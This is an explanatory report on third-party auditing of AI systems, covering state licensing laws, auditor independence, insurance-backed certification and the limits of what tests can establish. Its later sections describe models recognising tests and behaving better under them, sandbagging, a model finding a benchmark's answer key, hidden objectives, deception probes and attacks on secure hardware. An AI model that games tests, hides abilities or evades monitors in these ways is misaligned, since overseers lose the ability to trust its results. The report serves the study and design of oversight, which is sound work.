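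Their rules on independence also become stricter at each level. Auditors at AAL-1 must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 they also need income from a range of clients, and staff who move between an auditor and a developer must wait before working on that developer's audit. The rules require payment from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat results are a reason to require independent payment earlier, since the audits there were simple measurements and auditors paid by the companies they audited still falsified them.

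The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would probably gain work if audits became compulsory. That interest is a reason to have others decide how many audits the law should require, though it doesn't undermine the distinctions between the levels.

### Verification organisations with a state licence

Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations, wants governments to license AI auditors. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a government set the outcomes AI systems should achieve and license several independent verification organisations (IVOs), which work out the technical criteria and compete for clients. A developer that passes earns a seal of approval, and the government may add a legal benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits. A model loses its seal if it no longer meets the criteria, and an IVO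 loses its licence if it is no longer independent.

Unlike the bodies that write Europe's harmonised standards, an IVO would also judge whether its own paying clients meet the criteria it has written.

A developer choosing between two IVOs has a reason to prefer the more lenient one. New Zealand's private building certifiers competed for developers in the same way before the leaking homes came to light. Fathom answers that the state sets the outcomes and can withdraw licences. This could work if the outcomes are specific enough for the state to recognise a lenient IVO. An outcome such as "minimal risk of cyberattack" would let IVOs compete by interpreting it leniently.

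California has adopted a weaker version. Fathom was the source of the bill, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028 and set procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The developer may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

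That last rule prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still give next year's contract to somebody else, which Brundage and colleagues consider a problem even when the fee is fixed.

The legal benefit is also small. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A hospital whose agent sent patients the wrong doses could show the court its audit, and the court could still find it liable. This is far less protection than Fathom's model allows, so developers have less reason to volunteer. The weaker protection is also safer for the public, because an IVO's mistake doesn't deprive an injured patient of compensation.

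The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill anyway. It argued that firms would feel pressure to buy audits defensively if courts could consider them. It also objected that the state could designate an IVO with no accreditation, no minimum experience and no independently validated methods, and that customers would trust the designation regardless.

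The industry has a valid point about qualifications, although the agency can still include them in its criteria. But the Alliance had also welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed a planned state commission and the instruction to develop minimum safety standards. California has therefore kept the competing auditors from Fathom's design without the outcomes that were supposed to constrain them.

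Other laws deal with different parts of the problem.

| Bill | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Has the state designate IVOs, which developers may choose to use | Signed on 9 September, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from selling certain audits | Signed on 9 September, register due by 1 January 2029 |
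| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year | Signed in July |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study how the state should license IVOs | Enacted, with a licensing bill possible in early 2027 |

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers the California and Illinois laws, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also covers Virginia's. In Congress, there is a bipartisan discussion draft on independent verification, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

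AB 1405 gives the state some power over individual auditors. They must sign and date a statement on how they conducted each audit, and they may not seek a job with the client during the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also summarises, would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Without that ban, an auditor can give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

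Illinois is the only one of the three states that has made the audits compulsory. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for accountants, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law calls for a profession that doesn't exist. A legal duty might create the profession, as the demand for company accounts did for financial auditors, but the first audits will probably be uneven.

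### Audits tied to insurance

An insurer has a reason to want an accurate audit, because it can lose money if a client is riskier than the auditor reported. In the 1890s, American fire insurers financed UL, the organisation that later published UL 4600, because they wanted to know which electrical products caused fires.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, applies this idea. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, published the standard in 2025. The supplier of an agent hires an auditor from AIUC's approved list, which includes Schellman. The auditor examines the supplier's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data or take harmful actions. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every three months. AIUC also arranges insurance against losses the agent causes, and the test results influence the terms.

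Under AIUC-1, the supplier still chooses and pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed remains. AIUC's own incentives are also mixed, because it loses credibility with insurers if certified agents cause many losses but gains business with every supplier that passes. Brundage and colleagues suggest going further and having insurers pay the auditors directly.

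Even then, an insurer cares about a loss only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 million, and an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss and a separate 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Each risk costs the insurer an average of $100,000 a year. The larger one costs society an average of $10 million a year, but the insurer has no more reason to look for it than for the smaller one. Insurance therefore suits the payment agent better than a model that might help someone build a weapon.

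Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are few claims for AI agents. Until there are more, premiums will depend heavily on the audits they are supposed to keep rigorous.

### Who can dismiss the auditor?

Developers currently arrange most outside tests of frontier models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for such tests: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. In the last case the outsiders are closer to contractors than auditors. The developer decides when to involve them and how deep their assessment goes.

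| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses or accredits | Who can dismiss or disqualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm | The firm | An accreditor such as ANAB | The firm can switch, and the accreditor can withdraw accreditation |
| Developer's own arrangement | The developer | The developer or philanthropists | Nobody | The developer |
| IVO under SB 813 | The developer | Usually the developer | California's Government Operations Agency | The developer can switch, and the agency can end the designation |
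| AIUC-1 | The firm, from an approved list | The firm | AIUC | The firm can switch, and AIUC can withdraw approval |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The state regulator | The state regulator |

In all four AI arrangements, the audited company chooses its auditor and can replace it. Licensing stops the company from hiring a plainly unqualified auditor, but the company can still look for the most agreeable qualified one.

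An assessor can depend on a company for more than fees. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as the one in the attack. That sum would pay for an AAL-1 audit at the low end of the estimated range. Nothing suggests that METR softened its findings, but it could hardly have done the same work if OpenAI had refused.

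A central pool would not be expensive. California's main duties for frontier developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.2 per cent of its revenue. A regulator could collect the money as a levy and choose an auditor at random from those with the right expertise. Brundage and colleagues list pools and levies among the alternatives but recommend none of them, because the evidence is thin. The Gujarat experiment is only one study, but it tested this arrangement, and no comparable evidence supports letting the company choose its auditor.

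### Too few auditors

Choosing an auditor at random requires a pool of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants an audit team to have a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few organisations the size of METR or Apollo could supply such a team.

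The shortage makes ordinary rules on independence hard to apply. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, in equal shares, would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each, above both thresholds. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent. Many of the experts also own shares in developers they used to work for. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the client but let other team members disclose theirs, which is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce.

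They also propose training academics, who have many of the necessary skills, and letting large accounting firms work with small specialist groups under one lead auditor. The lead auditor would be responsible for the whole report, including any danger missed because it fell outside each subcontractor's part.

Liability could make the shortage worse. The French judgment against TÜV Rheinland gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but a nonprofit with 20 staff could not pay damages on that scale and might refuse to audit the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice. The European court's decision on PIP suggests that an auditor who has evidence of a problem and doesn't pursue it should remain liable despite such protection.

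### Secrets, friendships and seals of approval

Companies, like governments, have good reasons to keep some findings confidential. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic with the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has already lost the argument on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to follow political and commercial interests.

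An auditor can partly address this by judging the redactions too. METR once read the full version of a developer's safety document and could then state publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete audit report to the board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. A standard could also require the published version to give the reason for each cut.

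Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to like the people they are judging. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo still insists that auditors need access to staff above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. US law addresses the same tension in financial audits by requiring the lead partner to hand over to a colleague after five years. AI auditors could rotate more often, but there are so few of them that each would soon return to a company they knew.

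A public that sees only the seal may trust it too much. The PIP implants carried a European safety mark, and surgeons had no reason to doubt it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the people their systems affect. Concern for its reputation does not always keep an auditor honest, though supporters of audits often argue that it does. In support of that argument, the Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse may have frightened other auditors, but the risk of it did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

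Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each certificate, such as the model version and its safety settings, and downgrade the certificate automatically if any of them changed. A hospital could then look up whether the certificate still applied to the agent it was using. If PIP's certificate had depended on regular proof that the company was buying enough medical-grade silicone for the implants it sold, the certificate could have lapsed years before the French officials arrived.

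## What an outside auditor can establish about an AI model

The value of an AI audit depends on which claim the auditor is checking. An inspector could have quickly learned whether PIP's silicone was medical grade by sending a sample to a laboratory. An auditor can answer some questions about an AI model nearly as firmly, but no laboratory can yet determine whether a model has a hidden aim.

### Five kinds of safety claim

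| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm followed a process | "A named manager approved every change to the agent's access rights" | Records, system logs and interviews |
| The model has a capability | "The model can find new security flaws" | One success that the auditor has checked |
| A failure rate is below a limit | "The payment agent stops late at most once in 1,000 orders" | Enough independent trials under the conditions of use |
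| The model lacks a dangerous capability | "The model can't help a novice make a nerve agent" | Serious attempts to bring the capability out, all unsuccessful |
| The model has no hidden aim | "The model isn't secretly trying to avoid being shut down" | No accepted test |

Records can settle a claim about process unless somebody has falsified them. A single success can show that a model has a capability, provided the auditor checks how the model succeeded. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. During a test of web research called BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the style of the questions, worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. That took considerable skill, but the score no longer measured only web research.

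Failure is harder to interpret than success. If a model doesn't find a security flaw, it may lack the ability, the test harness may have limited its performance, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor who can retrain the model can investigate further. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training the models further on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability. Auditors can't always use this method, though, because for some dangerous skills good demonstrations don't exist or shouldn't be produced.

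Hidden aims are even harder to check for, because the auditor doesn't know which aim to look for. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* on this problem. A model that conceals an aim during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one, so test results alone can't prove that the aim is absent.

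### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a payment agent sends money to the wrong account in 1 of 100 real jobs but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90 per cent of tests. Its chance of misbehaving in any one test is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor would probably catch it.

If the agent recognises 99 per cent of tests, its chance of a clean run rises to 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. If it recognises every test, a clean run is certain, and an auditor would learn no more from three million trials than from three.

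An auditor can adjust the 3/*n* rule for tests that the agent recognises. If *r* is the share of tests it recognises, *n* clean trials support a failure rate in real use of at most about 3/(*n* × (1 − *r*)). For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1 per cent if the agent recognises no tests, 1 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent, and 10 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent. But the auditor doesn't know *r*. The formula also assumes that recognition varies by chance from trial to trial, whereas an agent might recognise the same simulated bank every time.

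Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer claims that it schemes in no more than 10 per cent of real cases. If other evidence suggests that the rate in use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, the real figure would be 25 per cent, and the model would exceed the claimed limit while appearing to meet it.

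They also prove that an auditor can't detect this difference from an average score. If one model shows a behaviour in every test and never in ordinary use, and another shows it half the time in both, each scores 50 per cent over an equal mix of tests and ordinary use. An auditor has to measure the two settings separately to tell the models apart, and many safety tests include no ordinary use.

If the auditor has good reason to think that the test provokes more misbehaviour than ordinary use does, the auditor can still treat the failure rate in the test as an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

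### Models that recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on classifying 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model on how well it ranked the tests above the real sessions, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

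These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble any developer's traffic.

Researchers can look for unprompted recognition inside a model. According to Anthropic figures cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, internal signs of it appeared in about 26 per cent of problems in a widely used coding test, 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 put its suspicion into words in about 9 per cent of transcripts. An auditor who only reads what a model writes may therefore miss much of the recognition.

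In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. A user of the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell whether the safety results are slightly too favourable or badly wrong.

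Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), tried to measure such an effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by taking a task that tempted models to cheat and adding one line that told them they were in a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold more widely, a buyer who relied on the 7 per cent figure would expect about a fifth of the cheating that actually occurs.

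Other studies found weaker effects. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models as chatbots and as robot controllers, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. But the danger may also be easiest to see in the situations that arouse suspicion, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the scene was a simulated test in which the correct response might be to refuse, but still carried out the instruction. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

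The best evidence of cause and effect comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning decreased it.

A model may also answer differently depending on who appears to be asking. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent user, according to Krywko. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. An auditor who logs in from a company address could therefore get slightly more cautious answers than a customer does.

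A standard that required auditors to report "test awareness" would have to define the term. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. A change in behaviour is the most useful kind to specify, because it bears directly on the safety claim and an auditor can measure it without access to the model's internals.

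Nobody can make that comparison for some tests, because the emergencies they simulate are too rare in ordinary conversations. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The model's responses had often included remarks that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

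### How investigators caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's engineers produced the same mismatch on purpose. Their software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect whether the car was in an official emissions test, which is run on a stand where the wheels turn but nobody steers.

More careful work in the same laboratory would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board, and found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested the instruments were not at fault. The European Union has since added a road test to the laboratory test.

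AI auditors can copy the method, although an agent's misconduct is harder to measure than exhaust fumes or the dust from Gujarat's chimneys. Investigators could also find the instructions for cheating in Volkswagen's software, because engineers had written them. A model's ability to recognise tests comes from training, and the developer may not know how to remove it. The comparison with Volkswagen is therefore about whether the test is valid, and a developer whose model behaves differently under test need not have cheated.

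### What each level of access allows

An auditor's access determines which explanations for a test result she can investigate.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's ordinary interface | Capabilities that the model shows, and failure rates in the situations she chooses |
| Documents | Descriptions of the design and training data, test reports and company records | Whether the company followed its process, and whether the records support its public statements |
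| Partial internals | Activations (the numbers a model computes while it works) and internal logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Whether signs of deception or test recognition appear inside the model |
| Full weights and training access | The trained parameters, the training data and the training process | Whether retraining brings out a hidden ability, and what in the training data might explain a behaviour |

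Seth and Sankarapu use these four levels and add a fifth for state bodies with legal powers of access, as in China. Building on 2024 work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, they treat the levels as an ordered scale, but documents don't fit neatly into one level. An auditor with the model's weights but no records couldn't learn who approved its release. A standard should therefore list the access each claim requires instead of asking for a level.

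### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the distance between the level of access assumed by the evidence that a law or framework accepts and the level that independent verifiers can actually get. They based the second level on what organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding special one-off arrangements. They introduce the term "fragile assurance" for a safety claim that an independent party can't reproducibly check, or that goes further than its evidence supports, even if the claim is true.

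The inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines issued after 2019 in 13 jurisdictions. The other four are for comparison: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, developers' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

For each row, Seth and Sankarapu identified what the text requires, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense, what evidence the text accepts, and what access that evidence assumes. They then gave it a colour. Green means that verifiers already have enough access, and amber that special access arrangements could close the gap. Red means that verification would need access or tools that independent verifiers don't have at scale. They discuss seven cases in detail:

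| Instrument | Access that the accepted evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Queries and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Queries and documents | Red |
| Singapore's generative AI framework and AI Verify | Queries | Part green, part amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Queries and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Queries and documents | Amber |
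| Council of Europe AI Convention | Queries | Amber |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Queries | Amber |

Singapore does best because its AI Verify toolkit mostly tests things outsiders can measure, such as robustness against specified inputs. The part marked amber covers hidden aims and deception, which the toolkit doesn't test.

The ratings don't follow from the definition. Outside evaluators can already query models, so any instrument whose evidence assumes only query access should be green. Eight such instruments in the full inventory are amber, including the OECD recommendation. Article 55 and SB 53 assume the same access but get different colours. The United Arab Emirates' strategy is amber although its row lists no access level.

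In practice, Seth and Sankarapu seem to have rated whether outsiders could verify the safety claims they read into each text. That is useful to ask, but the answer depends on how the text is interpreted. They rate SB 53 red because they take it to require claims that a model has no hidden objectives and only limited potential to escape control. But a developer could comply with the law by publishing an honest risk assessment that does not rule out these dangers.

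They partly acknowledge this objection, noting that many laws deliberately hold companies to a process because nobody can verify the outcome. They also disclose that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. One of the four was SB 53, yet they state that it has no civil penalties, when it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They count four red rows where their table has three, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice.

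Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, which develops tools for interpreting models and could gain business if regulators required the internal evidence that the paper recommends. The paper has no conflict-of-interest statement. These faults make the inventory a weaker measure of the gap's size. The argument about identical test records doesn't depend on the inventory, and the studies of test recognition support it independently.

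### Looking inside the model

If a model's answers can mislead, an auditor can examine the activations that produce them. One method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to detect a concept such as deception. The researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and tests the probe on answers that were not used to train it.

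Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research obtained these results in 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They needed the model's activations and a separate set of examples to test the probes on. Under current laws, independent verifiers generally can't get such access to closed models. Li and colleagues name the same obstacle to checking a model's internals for signs that it recognises a test.

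Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate can make most alarms false when deception is rare. Suppose a model deceives in 1 of every 1,000 responses. In a million responses, the probe would catch 950 to 990 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,990 honest ones. About ten in eleven alarms would be false. An auditor could still use the alarms to decide where to look, but could not treat one as proof. A probe trained on known kinds of deception may also miss a new kind.

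Some evidence suggests that auditors are more likely to find a model's hidden objective if they have access to its weights and training data. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that researchers had secretly trained to pursue a particular objective. The three teams with this access found the objective, and the team that could only query the model didn't. Seth and Sankarapu present this result as support for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

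Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of internal evidence. The auditor would use a probe to detect whether the model represents the relevant property, alter parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. The trial would set minimum scores that the developer could not negotiate down, and the auditor would publish failures as well as successes. They admit that this might only replace one fragile assurance with another, since a developer could train a model to do well on the probe. If the trial fails, they want governments to demand narrower claims.

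Interpretability requirements can tie a standard to a type of model, though not to a vendor. The proposed probes read the "residual stream", a component of the transformer design behind most current language models, so a standard that named it would exclude models with a different design. A neutral standard could require any detector to find at least 95 of 100 planted deceptive responses at a stated false alarm rate. The auditor would have to tune or retrain the detector for each model, and a firm that deploys someone else's closed model could not comply without the developer's help.

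### Proving which model took the test

A developer could also deceive an auditor by submitting a special version of its model. Some chips can prevent this with a trusted execution environment, an area designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the model, runs the auditor's test, and signs a record that links the fingerprint to the result, without showing the auditor the weights. If the machines that serve customers produce the same fingerprint, the auditor knows that customers are getting the model she tested.

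The signature does not show whether the test was any good. A model that recognises tests can do so as easily inside a sealed chip as outside one. Model size also limits which experiments can run in sealed hardware. Seth and Sankarapu report that probes and smaller internal experiments can run on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full experiments on models with 405 billion or more are not yet practical.

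The chip's security protections can also be broken. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from Intel and AMD chips, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation records. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a developer that runs its own data centre has that access. An auditor might therefore have to run the test in a building that the developer doesn't control.

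Secure hardware is the remedy most likely to favour one vendor, because the auditor has to trust keys that the chip's maker manages. Nvidia, Intel and AMD have different systems. A standard that required Nvidia's would put Google, which makes its own AI chips, at a disadvantage. A standard could instead accept any chip that produces the necessary record and has passed an independent security evaluation. Seth and Sankarapu's example of a computing limit for an audit, "one H100-day equivalent", is also measured against an Nvidia chip. The word "equivalent" allows for other chips, but the drafter would have to define it.

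Cryptographic proofs avoid this dependence on a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The auditor can check the proof on any computer, but producing it is slow. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that its system could prove an answer from a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 3,000 answers would take one such system about a month, though newer methods may be faster.

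Proof software often has to support each mathematical operation that a model uses, so a standard that named one proof system could exclude new model designs. A neutral standard would instead specify what the proof must establish and how hard it must be to forge. Like a signed record from a chip, the proof would show which model gave an answer but not whether the model had recognised the test.

### Watching models in use

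Monitoring a model after release is the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor needs samples of real use to measure how a model behaves now, and designed tests to look for dangers that have not yet occurred.

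Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of the parts of a system that change quickly, such as its settings and its responses to outside software, and a new review after a major release or a serious incident. These checks could catch a change that invalidates an earlier audit.

Monitoring can miss rare events too. If a model misbehaves once in a million sessions and the auditor reads 10,000 at random, she has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a case. Automatic filters can search more sessions, but they miss some misconduct and raise false alarms. Samples of real use also contain private information. For a risk such as help with a biological weapon, finding the misconduct after it happens may be too late.

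Developers can test a new model on some ordinary use by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model continue. Li and colleagues examined this method, which OpenAI researchers had proposed. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the models that classified the conversations still scored them differently depending on which developer's model had written the original, so the replayed conversations were not a neutral sample of real use.

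A rule that the developer must monitor every session would favour models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on a hospital's private machines. A standard could stay neutral by making whoever operates the system responsible for monitoring it, and by specifying what to record and when to report it. But such a rule would have no effect on a criminal who runs a downloaded copy.

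### Two views of deep audits

Seth and Sankarapu doubt that behavioural tests can support the most serious safety claims, while Brundage and colleagues argue that audits with deep access can justify confidence. They are mostly discussing different claims, so they disagree less than it may seem.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, but not for claims that a model has no hidden aims or does not deceive. Brundage and colleagues focus largely on whether a company is telling the truth. Even at their highest assurance level, an auditor might establish that the company carried out no secret training runs and still not know whether the model it trained openly has a hidden aim.

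Developers today can judge whether a model has hidden aims only by combining several kinds of incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained the models, and tests of the models themselves. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

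An outside auditor with deep access could check each part of such an argument and find errors the company missed. That would justify more confidence than the company's word alone. The audit would not produce a failure rate or a pass mark, and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

According to Stan, the auditors in the White House accord are to monitor "model safety", which could refer to any of the five kinds of claim. An auditor could avoid promising too much by reporting on each kind separately. For example, a report could say, "The company followed its release procedure. Version 4.1 failed in 2 of 3,000 trials with customers' settings. We found no sign of a hidden aim, but our methods could not reliably have detected one."
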